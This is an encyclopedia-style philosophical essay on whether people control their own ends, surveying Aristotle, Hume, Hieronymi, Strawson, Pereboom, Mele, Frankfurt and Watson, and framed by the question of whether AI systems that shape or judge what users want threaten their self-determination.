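# Do people control their own ends? Self-determination and AI that shapes or judges what people want

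## What it means to control an end

Self-determination, which philosophers also call personal autonomy, means governing one's life by ends that are one's own. An end is what a person aims at, such as good health or a law degree, and a means is whatever they use to achieve it. People have some control over their means. They can take the bus instead of the train, for example. Philosophers have long disputed whether people also control their ends. The question now matters in practice because people discuss their plans with AI systems, which may influence what users want or have to judge what they want. If people never controlled their ends, it is hard to say what an AI system could take from them.

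### Kinds of end

Ends form chains in which one serves the next. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the example of bridle-making, which serves horsemanship, which serves war. The bridle is the bridle-maker's end and the rider's means, so the same thing can be an end for one purpose and a means for another.

In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz uses a two-mile run to distinguish kinds of ends. Suppose a woman wakes up wanting to go for one. If she wants to run because it will keep her healthy, the run is an instrumental end, a cause of something else she wants. If she wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive end, because running is itself the exercise rather than a cause of it. If she wants to run just for the sake of it, the run is a final end, one she wants for itself and not only for what it leads to.

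A single run can be more than one of these at once. Aristotle saw a similar overlap in honour and pleasure, which people choose partly for their own sake and partly because they expect to be happier for having them. He thought nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else.

People can judge an instrumental or constitutive end by something further that they want. If the runner finds that the road is ruining her knees and doing nothing for her health, she has a reason to stop. If she only wanted exercise, she can compare running with a stationary bicycle and ask which takes less time. People can't judge a final end this way because they want it for its own sake, which is why most of the dispute about whether people control their ends is about final ends.

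Economists and AI researchers talk about preferences more often than ends. A preference ranks one option above another, and it may or may not express an end. Someone can prefer the cup on the left to an identical one on the right without aiming at anything.

### The old doubt

In Book III of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate only about matters which their own actions can change and whose outcome is uncertain. They do not deliberate about solstices or droughts, which they cannot affect, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for Scythia. Aristotle then adds a further limit: "It is not about ends, but about means that we deliberate." A physician already aims to heal, and an orator to persuade. Each asks what would bring that end about, then what would bring *that* about, until they reach something they can do straight away. He compares this to working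 out how to construct a geometrical figure, where the last step of the analysis is the first step of the drawing. If a step proves impossible, say because it needs money that nobody can raise, the person gives up the plan.

Aristotle's remark implies that the end is already set when deliberation starts. It is less sweeping than it sounds, because a physician may have wondered, years earlier, whether to go into medicine. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas allows for this in *Summa Theologiae*. The physician takes health as a fixed starting point, but for someone in charge of the patient's soul, health or sickness may be a matter of choice, because the good of the body then serves a further end. Only the last end, happiness, is never a matter of choice. On this reading, people can choose their other ends, but only as means to happiness.

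In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reasoning works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and finds out what causes what, but that neither moves anybody who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but would have no use for the figure without caring about the debt or something else the figure might help with. Hume also argued that reasoning cannot hold back a desire by itself, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reasoning supplies no impulses. He concluded, in his best-known line, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

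Hume also argues that passions, his word for desires and emotions generally, cannot conflict with reason because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world and so cannot be false. In this respect, a passion is like being thirsty or being over five feet tall. Hume accepts the consequences, including that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. People can call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when they choose means that will not work, but even then the error is in the belief.

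This leaves reasoning with a good deal of indirect influence. Hume says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and that the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him he is wrong. But in his view, reasoning cannot determine what a person wants for its own sake. In a later text, *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to be healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no reason to offer. He might instead have said that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, and the questions would have stopped there. Hume argues that they have to stop somewhere, since one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another without end.

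Aristotle's point is about where deliberation begins. Hume's is stronger, because it implies that no reasoning could show a final end to be a mistake. Neither holds that ends never change. Hume's view in particular has lasted. Schmidtz describes how the social sciences built a model of rational choice that takes ends as given, and quotes Bertrand Russell's statement that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Schmidtz and other philosophers disagree, and think that people can reason about final ends too.

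### Four things "control" can mean

Both doubts are about reasoning, which is only one way a person might control an end. The philosopher David Shoemaker observes in *Empathic Control?* (2022) that writers in debates about free will have nearly always used "control" to mean voluntary control, an exercise of choice. Voluntary control of an end would mean wanting something simply by deciding to, the way one raises a hand.

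Most philosophers assume that nobody can adopt an end simply because it would be good to have. The fullest explanation concerns belief. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Pamela Hieronymi (2004) distinguishes the question of whether a belief is true from the question of whether it would be good to have. Suppose a man's life depends on his testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and he is a terrible liar. He has an excellent reason to want to believe in the butler's innocence. But the danger he is in has no bearing on whether the butler did it, and to believe something is to have settled whether it is so. His reason can only support a plan to get himself to believe it. Hieronymi argues that intentions work the same way. A government may see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack and still think that retaliating would be wrong. In that case, the intention's value as a deterrent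 does not by itself produce the intention.

That paper does not deal with desire, but Hieronymi's later summary of her work, *Research Overview* (2010), lists desire and preference among the attitudes for which there seem to be reasons of this wrong kind, and holds that no such attitude can be had at will. Yonatan Shemmer disagrees in *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004), saying that the assumption that people cannot desire at will is widely accepted but has little to support it. Shemmer draws on a puzzle that goes back to Hume, in which two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but the one who gets help first has no motive left to return it. The puzzle assumes that this farmer cannot just decide to want to return the help.

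People who cannot produce an attitude directly may still be able to work on it. Hieronymi calls this *managerial control* and compares it to the control people have over cars and coffee cups. Someone worried about whether friends got home in a storm can call them in the hope of coming to believe that they are safe. Someone with an anxious temperament can take medication. People usually manage their wants through habits, company and medicine. Like control over a coffee cup, this control has limits, and it is possible only because the thing being managed behaves in regular ways. Other people can exercise it too. Hieronymi remarks in passing that people can manage the beliefs of others quite effectively.

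*Evaluative control*, also her term, is changing an attitude by changing one's mind about the reasons for it. Suppose a woman believes that the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes, then learns that she will have to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. In reaching that conclusion she has already changed her belief, and there is no further step that could go wrong. If she changed her mind about which shoes to wear, she would still have to change her shoes. How far people have this sort of control over what they want is less clear than it is for belief. Hume's fruit looks like an example, because the longing rested on an opinion about the taste and went away when the opinion did. But Hume would deny that a final end can change in this way.

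*Ultimate control* requires much more. A person would have to be the original source of their own character and ends, with nothing earlier that explains them. Robert Kane (2009), in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, defends a similar requirement for free will, that people be ultimately responsible for forming their own characters and purposes. Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no one can meet this requirement because nothing can be the cause of itself.

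A person can have some of these kinds of control over a desire and lack others. A man who has smoked for twenty years and wants to be rid of the wish to smoke cannot get rid of it by deciding to. He can decide not to light the cigarette in his hand, but that is control over an action, and the craving may go on all evening. He has some managerial control, since he can wear a nicotine patch and stay away from the bar where his friends smoke, and over a few months the wish may weaken. He has evaluative control over only part of the wish. If part of it comes from thinking that cigarettes help him concentrate, that part may go when he finds that they do not. The bodily craving does not depend on such an opinion and can persist despite good arguments against smoking. As for ultimate control, he did not choose a body that took so readily to nicotine, and he probably did not choose to be someone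 who worries about his lungs, which is why he wants to quit.

The mix can differ from one smoker to the next. A sixteen-year-old who lives with smokers and has no money for patches may have completely changed her mind about cigarettes but have almost no way of managing the craving. The mix also differs from one want to another. Someone who wants to become a nurse can usually say why, so rethinking those reasons can affect the want more than it would affect a craving.

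### A student's change of plan

In an invented case, a law student who wants to be a judge talks with an AI assistant about the future once a week. After six months, the student wants to teach instead. Was the change the student's own?

Someone who says no might mean that nobody's ends are their own, with or without the assistant. Or they might mean that the assistant interfered with control the student would otherwise have had. Both ideas appear in the literature on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people who achieve all their goals can still lack control if they had no hand in setting them. The paper also mentions the opposing argument that humans never had control and so cannot lose it.

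In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Daniele Cavalli separates free will from autonomy, which are easily confused in such arguments. Free will is mainly a question about causes, while autonomy is the capacity to act on reasons one can genuinely call one's own. A person could then be unsure about free will and still have a definite view about autonomy, although Cavalli thinks doubts about either tend to weaken confidence in the other.

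The student's case, like any similar case, raises two questions. Do people control their ends, and if so, in which of the four senses? And does a system that shapes those ends, or judges what they are, threaten self-determination?

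## The view that nobody controls their ends

Sceptics about control over ends deny that people are the source of what they want, though they can grant that people often do what they want. Most of these sceptics think this lack of control also undermines free will and moral responsibility.

### Schopenhauer's prize essay

In 1839 the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer won a competition held by the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences with an essay arguing that self-consciousness cannot prove that the human will is free. He published the essay in *The Two Fundamental Problems of Ethics* (1841, English edition 2009). In *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Sommers quotes a popular saying credited to Schopenhauer, that a man can do what he wants but "cannot determine what he wants".

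Janaway (2012), in *Necessity, responsibility and character*, explains Schopenhauer's argument. In the ordinary sense, people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they will. A man at a street corner can turn left if he wills to, and right if he wills to. Schopenhauer accepts this, but asks whether a man who willed to turn left could equally have willed to turn right. Applying the ordinary sense of freedom to this question would mean asking whether he can will in accordance with his will, which raises the same question about that further will. The man may insist that his willing depends only on himself. Schopenhauer thinks this adds nothing, because when the man looks inward he cannot tell himself and his will apart.

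Schopenhauer then turns to the outside world, where he holds that everything happens necessarily, as the effect of some cause. He thinks this is as true of people as of stones, plants and animals. Unlike animals, people can be moved by thoughts as well as by the things in front of them, so they can consider one motive after another before acting. But in his view they always act on the strongest motive. He imagines a man who has finished work at six in the evening and tells himself that he could go to the theatre, climb the tower to see the sunset or leave town for ever, but is freely choosing to go home to his wife. Schopenhauer compares him to water in a pond that thinks it could rise up in waves or shoot into the air, but is freely choosing to lie still. Water can do those things, but only when something causes it to, such as a storm or a fountain.

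The same motive moves different people differently. Schopenhauer attributes this to character, a person's basic dispositions to act, which he thinks are inborn and never change. In his view, teaching can give people new motives by correcting their beliefs, but moralising can no more reshape their character than tending an oak can make it bear apricots. This claim goes well beyond the popular saying. If it were true, people could not manage their deepest wants even slowly and indirectly. Schopenhauer supports it with proverbs, poets and ancient authors, but Janaway remarks that these show only that many people have believed it. Janaway also points out that the argument from causes does not need this claim. A character that changed over the years could still, together with the person's motives at the time, determine each action.

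Schopenhauer still held people responsible. He thought they were right to feel that they are the doers of their deeds, but that they are really responsible for their character. In his view, a hungry man who steals an apple could have left it alone only if he had been a different man. To explain this responsibility, Schopenhauer borrowed Immanuel Kant's idea of a self outside time and causes, and said that this self is free. Janaway argues that such a self could not coherently belong to one individual rather than another, which leaves the individual with no freedom of will.

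### The Basic Argument

Strawson reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that everything has a cause. He is arguing against moral responsibility, but the central steps of what he calls the Basic Argument are about how people come to have their ends. The fullest version in his 1994 paper has ten steps:

1. The actions that matter here are those people perform for a reason, not reflexes or mindless habits.
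2. What people do for a reason depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
3. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects.
4. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
5. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some "principles of choice", meaning preferences, values or ideals to choose by.
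6. So they must be truly responsible for having those principles too.
7. That requires having chosen the principles, again consciously and for reasons.
8. But that choice needed still earlier principles.
9. And so on. True self-determination would mean completing an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.
10. So true moral responsibility is impossible.

Suppose that a woman who used to be stingy decides at thirty to become generous, and succeeds. She chose this because she had come to think that people who help others live better lives, so to be truly responsible for her generosity she must be truly responsible for that conviction. Perhaps she chose the conviction too, when she decided at twenty to model herself on her open-handed grandmother rather than her thrifty father. But she picked her grandmother because she already admired warmth more than prudence. If she had also chosen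 to admire warmth, she would have needed an earlier preference to choose by, and tracing these preferences back soon leads to a small child who simply liked being at her grandmother's house. Her first choice must have depended on preferences she had not chosen, because without any preferences she would have had nothing to choose by.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility in a very strong sense, which he explains with the story of heaven and hell. If people have it, it at least makes sense to suppose that it could be just to punish some of them with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. He thinks most people believe they have this sort of responsibility, whether or not they believe in hell.

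The fourth step may look too demanding, since most people form their characters gradually and without deciding to. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson gives a more everyday version of the argument that does not mention a series of choices. Heredity and early experience, for which people are not responsible, make them the way they are at first. They may later try to change, but what they try to change, how they go about it and how far they succeed all depend on how they already are. The woman's persistence at thirty had earlier causes, as did her admiration for her grandmother.

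*Moral Responsibility and Foundationalism* makes the argument more general. It describes a God who has made infinitely many choices, each flowing from a state of character that an earlier choice produced. Everything in God's character is then chosen, so the ninth step would not apply. The paper argues that God would still not be responsible, because no choice or state in the series has any responsibility of its own to pass on to the next. Similarly, it argues, things can be valuable because of their relation to something else only if something is valuable in itself.

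Most critics reject the third step, from responsibility for actions to responsibility for character. Strawson himself thinks that anyone who accepts it must also accept his conclusion. But that step matters less to whether people control their ends. Someone could reject it, and believe that people deserve praise and blame for what they do, while still accepting that nobody is the original source of their own ends.

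### Why chance does not help

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is false, people may seem to have some room to make themselves. Kane finds this room in difficult choices. Suppose the woman, early in her efforts to be generous, has a bonus and is torn between paying her cousin's rent and going on holiday. According to Kane, her effort to decide may be partly undetermined, so her existing character does not fully explain what she chooses. If she pays the rent, she has helped to make herself generous and is ultimately responsible for doing so.

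Strawson asks why she is not merely lucky. Kane grants that her existing character shaped the effort, and she was not the original source of that character. Whatever her character left open was chance, for which she is no more responsible than for her genes. Strawson adds that if responsibility required determinism to be false, nobody could ever know whether anyone was responsible, because nothing could show that it is false.

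The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a related objection in his 2014 book, which *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* summarizes. He considers a decision in which a person's moral and self-interested motives are equally strong. If earlier events leave the outcome open and nothing else is involved, nothing about the person settles what they decide. He calls this the problem of the disappearing agent.

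One way to give the agent a role in the decision is to suppose that the self is separate from its character. The woman feels drawn both to the holiday and to helping her cousin, and then she herself decides between them. Strawson thinks the same problem arises for this self, because it must have some nature that explains its decision, and she did not choose that nature either. Pereboom is more willing to allow that such a self could have the control that responsibility requires, but he rejects the idea because he cannot reconcile it with the best physical theories.

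### Plum and Ernie

Compatibilists think that free will is compatible with determinism. Most of them ask whether a person can respond to reasons, for example, or is free of compulsion, and not where the person's character originally came from. Pereboom uses his four-case argument to try to show that no such conditions are enough. In each case, a man named Plum decides to kill someone named White for selfish reasons while meeting the usual compatibilist conditions. He thinks the matter over, acts on desires he wants to have, is not driven by an irresistible urge, and is generally capable of guiding his actions by moral reasons.

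In the first case, neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have decided this otherwise. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that he would make this decision when the occasion came. In the third, Plum's community trained him to be selfish before he could prevent or change it. In the fourth, he had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature lead him to the same decision.

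Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case, meaning that Plum does not deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good blaming him might do. He then argues that the differences between one case and the next are too slight to make Plum responsible. The second case differs from the first mainly in how long ago the neuroscientists acted, and it would be arbitrary to say that forty years make a difference when a few seconds do not. Whether scientists or neighbours shaped his reasoning should not matter either. The last step removes everyone who made Plum selfish. To show that this does not make him responsible, Pereboom imagines the first two cases with the neuroscientists replaced by a machine that arose by chance and that nobody designed. Plum still seems not to be responsible, so control by other people cannot be what made him not responsible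 in the original cases. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases because factors beyond his control determined his decision.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), compares two people in a deterministic world. The first is created by the goddess Diana, who wants a particular event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out what will bring it about and assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, accordingly. It grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who, thirty years later, thinks carefully about what to do and does exactly what Diana planned. She never interferes with him after creating the zygote. The second person's zygote came about in the usual way. According to the argument, Ernie does not act freely, and there is no relevant difference between him and the second person, so the second person does not act freely either.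 Mele set out the argument without endorsing its conclusion.

Both arguments depend on the claim that two cases do not differ in any way that matters, Pereboom's three times and Mele's once. Both also depend on readers sharing a judgement about the strangest case, and that judgement is probably less secure for Ernie than for Plum with the button. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, says that people seem much less responsible when others are actively manipulating them than when someone merely designed them to act badly.

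### Changing oneself without creating oneself

On this view, people can still change some of their ends. Strawson says that people can change themselves in some respects, though he thinks that North Americans tend to exaggerate how much and Europeans perhaps to underestimate it. When Sommers asks him about the saying attributed to Schopenhauer, he replies that in one way it is "not quite true". A lazy person who would like to love exercise can make themselves do it every day and may come to enjoy it, or even get addicted. The same might work for someone who dislikes olives. But such a person did not choose the wish to love exercise. That wish might have come from a further wish to have it, but the explanation eventually reaches a want that came from their genes or upbringing.

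Compatibilists reply that people can control their lives without having created themselves. They think an adult who is not acting under hypnosis, threats or an obsession has all the control that responsibility requires. Some add conditions about how people relate to their own desires. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that a desire is truly someone's own when they endorse it. Strawson does not deny that people have this kind of control, or that most adults are fully responsible in an everyday sense, but he argues that this does not amount to the responsibility people believe they have.

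As evidence, he describes someone who goes to buy a cake with their last ten-pound note and finds a charity collector on the steps of the shop. What to do with the money seems completely up to them, even if they believe in determinism. He also reports that his argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. But philosophy students discussing free will with Strawson are not a good sample of ordinary opinion, and the person with the ten-pound note may only be noticing that nobody is forcing them.

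Ultimate control may not be worth wanting, even if people believe they have it. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that if an ideal of freedom contradicts itself, "we should hardly feel bereft" when we learn that we cannot have it. Klemick adds that a self that created itself would have to choose all its values with none to guide it, and so would have no reason to choose good ones. People usually want only to get rid of the particular desires that keep them from acting as they think they should. They also have some influence over what they care about, because caring about something usually grows through acting on it. Klemick reports being unable to think of any important personal value that took hold without this. The woman who spent years giving money away when she could have kept it did not choose her first feelings about her grandmother, but the giving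 helped to make her generous.

### Is Plum free?

Compatibilists have to reject one of Pereboom's two premises. They can't just say that control never required self-creation, because Plum meets their conditions and still seems not to be responsible. Those who give a "hard-line" reply accept that the four cases are alike, but deny that Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Those who give a "soft-line" reply say that one of the steps between the cases makes a difference.

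Michael McKenna defends the first option in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008). He runs Pereboom's argument in reverse, starting with the ordinary man in the fourth case. He says it is not clear that this man lacks responsibility. If nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, it is not clear that the man in the first case lacks it either.

Pereboom replies that McKenna's starting point settles the question too early. He thinks that before considering strange cases, people should have no settled view about whether ordinary people in a deterministic world are responsible, and should be open to anything that might clarify the matter. The button case could then change their minds. This is a fair answer to the claim that doubt carries over from the fourth case to the first, but it does not show that people should trust their judgement about the button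 more than their judgement about everyone they know. Someone who is surer that ordinary adults can be responsible than that the manipulated Plum cannot be has no reason to change their view. They must accept, though, that Plum may be responsible for a killing he would not have committed unless someone else had pressed a button.

Soft-line replies avoid this by finding something wrong with Plum in the first case that is not wrong with ordinary people. The 2001 version of the argument made this easy, because the neuroscientists controlled Plum's brain from moment to moment. Critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (2010), objected that such control would leave Plum with no agency. Pereboom then reduced the control to a single button press that makes Plum more selfish, as he sometimes is anyway. He compares Plum to a sports fan whose worst traits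 come out when the home team loses, but who still acts as an agent. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation prevents Plum from exercising intentional agency.

Turyn thinks Plum keeps his ability to decide for reasons, but the neuroscientists partly mask it. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although the packing keeps it from breaking. If someone who hates the sound of falling styrofoam stamps on the package just as it lands, the glass breaks, but not because it was fragile. Similarly, Plum reaches a decision he might have reached by himself, but his ability to reason plays a smaller part in it than it normally would. Turyn argues that masking often excuses people in everyday life. Nobody blames a paramedic for failing to save a patient if someone else has handcuffed her to a streetlight, though they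 would if she had handcuffed herself to avoid helping. Determinism by itself does not mask anything, so the ordinary man in the fourth case does not have this excuse.

Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible in the second case, because the neuroscientists act only at the start of his life and do not interfere with his reasoning afterwards, so nothing masks his ability when he decides to kill. The same reasoning would make Ernie responsible, since Diana does not touch him after she creates the zygote. A soft-line reply that rests on what happens at the moment of decision therefore becomes a hard-line reply about anyone whose character somebody else designed in advance. To avoid that, a compatibilist would need a reason why the origin of a person's character matters, and that reason would have to apply to Plum's programmers and Diana but not to ordinary parents and genes.

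### The control that remains

The regress argument is the hardest of these to answer, and it rules out ultimate control. Many compatibilists accept this and dispute only whether it matters. The manipulation arguments are weaker. Even if they succeed in showing that people in a deterministic world do not deserve blame in Pereboom's sense, they do not show that people have no influence over what they want.

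Pereboom's own proposals depend on people having some control over their ends. He would like to replace blame based on desert with a practice that looks to the future. When someone has behaved badly, others would ask why they did it and whether they think it was right, to help them recognise the disposition behind it. They could then ask the person to try to get rid of that disposition. This would be pointless if people could never change what they are disposed to want. The practice requires at least managerial control, and the questions would do more good if people could also change what they want by reconsidering their reasons.

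Determinism does not make thinking things over pointless either. Pereboom argues that someone can deliberate rationally while believing that earlier causes determine everything they do, if they meet two conditions. First, they must not be certain which option they will take, or believe that something they regard as settled rules one of them out. Second, they must believe that if they judge one option best, they will normally act on that judgement. The second condition explains why, in an example of Peter van Inwagen's, a man who knows that one of two doors is locked, but not which, cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. He does not believe that deciding on a door would get him through it. A law student wondering whether to become a teacher could meet both conditions, whatever had caused her to wonder.

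The regress has no bearing on voluntary control, which is whether people can start to want something just by deciding to. It also does not settle whether they have evaluative control over their final ends. People can correct beliefs that they did not choose to have. A woman who learned the wrong date for a battle from a teacher can look up the right one. If the teacher instead gave her a final end, such as winning for its own sake, it is less obvious what she could check it against. Hume thought there was nothing to check it against, but his reason was that desires cannot be true or false, which does not depend on where they come from.

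## The view that an end is yours if you endorse it and came to it the right way

Even if nobody creates themselves, some of a person's ends may be their own and others not. A smoker who wants to quit chose neither his craving nor his concern for his lungs, yet the concern seems more his own. Harry Frankfurt tried to explain why, and later philosophers have mostly responded with counterexamples.

### Three addicts

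Frankfurt set out his view in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson reprinted the essay in *Free Will* (1982), together with his own reply to it, *Free Agency* (1975).

Frankfurt begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

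He then describes three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he gives in, he can truthfully say that he took the drug against his will, although the craving was literally his. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he does not care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted to be an addict and would try to bring his craving back if it started to fade.

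Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", including animals, small children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can be good at reasoning about means. A wanton addict, for example, may plan carefully how to get his next dose, but he never considers whether to want it. Frankfurt holds that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes, objects that an adult without them would surely still be a person.

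On this account, people have free will when they are free to have the will they want. The willing addict lacks free will, because his craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt argued in 1971 that he still takes the drug freely, and may be responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him, even though he can't control whether he has it.

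None of this depends on whether determinism is true. Earlier causes or chance could produce a person who has exactly the desires they want to have. In his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) says that determinism threatens people's power but not their freedom. He also rejects the step in Strawson's argument that requires people to have brought about their own characters. In Frankfurt's view, people take responsibility for their characters, and so become responsible for them, when they identify with some of their attitudes and not others, whatever caused those attitudes. This usually takes no effort. Most people accept most of what they find in themselves, and their acceptance counts whether it is glad or resigned.

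The lectures also connect endorsement with having an end. Frankfurt imagines that a desire to kill his beloved son comes to him out of nowhere and horrifies him. Some philosophers would say that the desire gives him a weak reason to act on it, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt thinks it gives him no reason at all. In his view, a desire by itself only raises the question of whether to accept it, and since he rejects this one, killing his son is not one of his ends. For the same reason, the unwilling addict's craving does not give him an end, however often it makes him act.

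### The regress of endorsements

Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires. Suppose a violinist wants both to practise and to go dancing, and wants the desire to practise to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt would say that she has sided with practising. But perhaps she picked up that second-order desire from a strict teacher and is as indifferent to it as the wanton addict is to his cravings. If so, it is just one more desire in the conflict. If it needs a third-order desire to make it hers, the third will need a fourth, and so on.

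Frankfurt anticipated the regress, and his first answer was that it ends when someone identifies *decisively* with a first-order desire. A man who is fully committed to his work can say that the question of whether he wants to want to concentrate on it does not arise. Watson replied that this is an arbitrary refusal to go further. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that people cannot just decide that no questions remain. If the matter is unresolved, a discerning observer will still have questions about it, and a desire does not gain authority because the person ran out of stamina and stopped there.

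Frankfurt's later answers depend on the idea of being *wholehearted*, or free of conflict about what one wants. Peeters (2016) describes how they developed in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. The first compares endorsing a desire to checking a sum. Someone could keep checking a column of figures forever, but it is not arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect the next check to differ. Likewise, people can stop examining a desire when they find no conflict and expect none. The comparison helps less than it seems to. Agreement between checks is evidence of a right answer that exists whether or not anyone checks, but Frankfurt does not think a desire has to match any such standard outside the person.

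His second answer, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), was that a wholehearted person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that they have no tendency to change their condition. The regress cannot start because satisfaction is not a further belief, feeling or decision that would itself need endorsing.

That does stop the regress, but Peeters, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, points out that people can lack any tendency to change because they are depressed, bored or lazy. Frankfurt says the satisfaction has to involve some self-awareness. Peeters asks how the mere absence of a tendency to change could involve that, when Frankfurt's account of reflection relies on higher-order desires. A reasonable reply is that the violinist can think about why she practises, find nothing she wants to alter and think no further about it. She has reflected, even though her satisfaction is not a further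 act of reflection. But a depressed man can also think about his life and leave it as it is because he cannot imagine anything better, and it would be odd to call his ends his own for that reason.

Velleman also doubts that people can disown desires in the way Frankfurt describes. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks this effort to cut himself off from his hatred made him ill. Frankfurt replied that the Rat Man had hidden his hatred from himself, whereas a person can reject a desire while being fully aware of it. This seems right about the unwilling addict, who is fully aware of his craving. But it does not show that the craving is not his, and by 2005 Frankfurt was saying that rejected desires are still ours in a "gross literal sense", even if they are not what we really want.

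Watson replaces orders of desire with a distinction between wanting something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though neither sees anything good in doing so. A person's values, for Watson, are the ends and principles they would put forward in a cool and honest moment as making for a good and defensible life. On this view, people act freely when their values determine what they do. He also thinks this is closer to how people make decisions. The violinist is more likely to ask whether to practise tonight than which of her desires she would like to be effective.

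This explains why a person's values have more authority than their urges. People can reject one of their values by judging it against the others, but they cannot reject all of them at once, because they would then have nothing to judge by. Watson adds that upbringing can leave people with desires that sound like values but are not. Someone who no longer sees any reason to stay married may still shrink from divorce because they learned as a child that it was wicked.

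### What people cannot help caring about

Frankfurt does not think that judgements of value determine what someone's ends are. People can see that a thing is valuable and reasonably take no interest in it, because it has no place in their lives. They need to know what to *care* about, which in his sense means wanting something and also wanting to go on wanting it. A man who idly wants to flick a crumb off the table would not mind if the desire vanished, but a woman who cares about her garden would be troubled to find herself losing interest, and would probably try to revive it.

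Nobody can start or stop caring about something just by deciding to, especially something they love. Frankfurt uses "love" to mean a selfless concern for the good of something in particular, such as a person, a tradition or an ideal. He thinks that people's final ends come from love, and that love does not rest on reasons. Children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love does not usually come from noticing how valuable the children are. Loving a child then gives parents many reasons to act, since they have a reason to do whatever would help the child.

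Frankfurt calls this *volitional necessity*. The parents cannot help loving the child, so they cannot help treating the child's good as a reason. Addicts cannot help themselves either, but Frankfurt says that addicts are forced to act against their will, while lovers are wholly behind what they have to do. No part of a wholehearted lover wants to stop loving, so they could not even try to, and the power that love has over them is their own.

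Frankfurt makes this easier by stipulating that lovers never waver, though he admits that real people are usually too mixed up for that. His example of the willing addict is also a problem for the contrast, because the addict endorses his craving as firmly as any lover endorses his love. The difference may be that the addict would still be addicted if he changed his mind, whereas love, in Frankfurt's sense, would not survive that.

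Frankfurt uses volitional necessity to answer Hume's example of someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger. He agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he thinks anyone would call the person crazy and mean it literally. For most people, choosing to destroy the world is unthinkable. Frankfurt says a man who carefully weighed the options and decided, on balance, to spare the world would already have something wrong with him. He thinks nearly everyone shares certain cares of this kind, such as staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and having at least some contact with other people. Other loves vary from person to person, and can come and go within one life.

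This leaves people with no voluntary control over what they love, but with some managerial control, because they can arrange their lives so that love is more likely to grow or fade. They also have something like evaluative control, because they can be wrong about the things they love and about themselves. Someone who cares about both worldly success and peace of mind may find that pursuing one spoils the other, and may discover which they love more by learning what each involves. But once people know all they can about these things and about themselves, Frankfurt says, "there is nothing else to get right". If two people then love things that cannot both survive, they may have no way to settle the conflict by reason, and will have to keep apart or fight.

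So whether people's ends are their own is a different question from whether they control them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar distinction. A desire might be truly ours because we have the right kind of control over it, or because it plays a certain part in our lives or fits with our other desires. A mother who could not stop loving her son if she tried has little control over that end, but it would be strange to tell her it was not hers.

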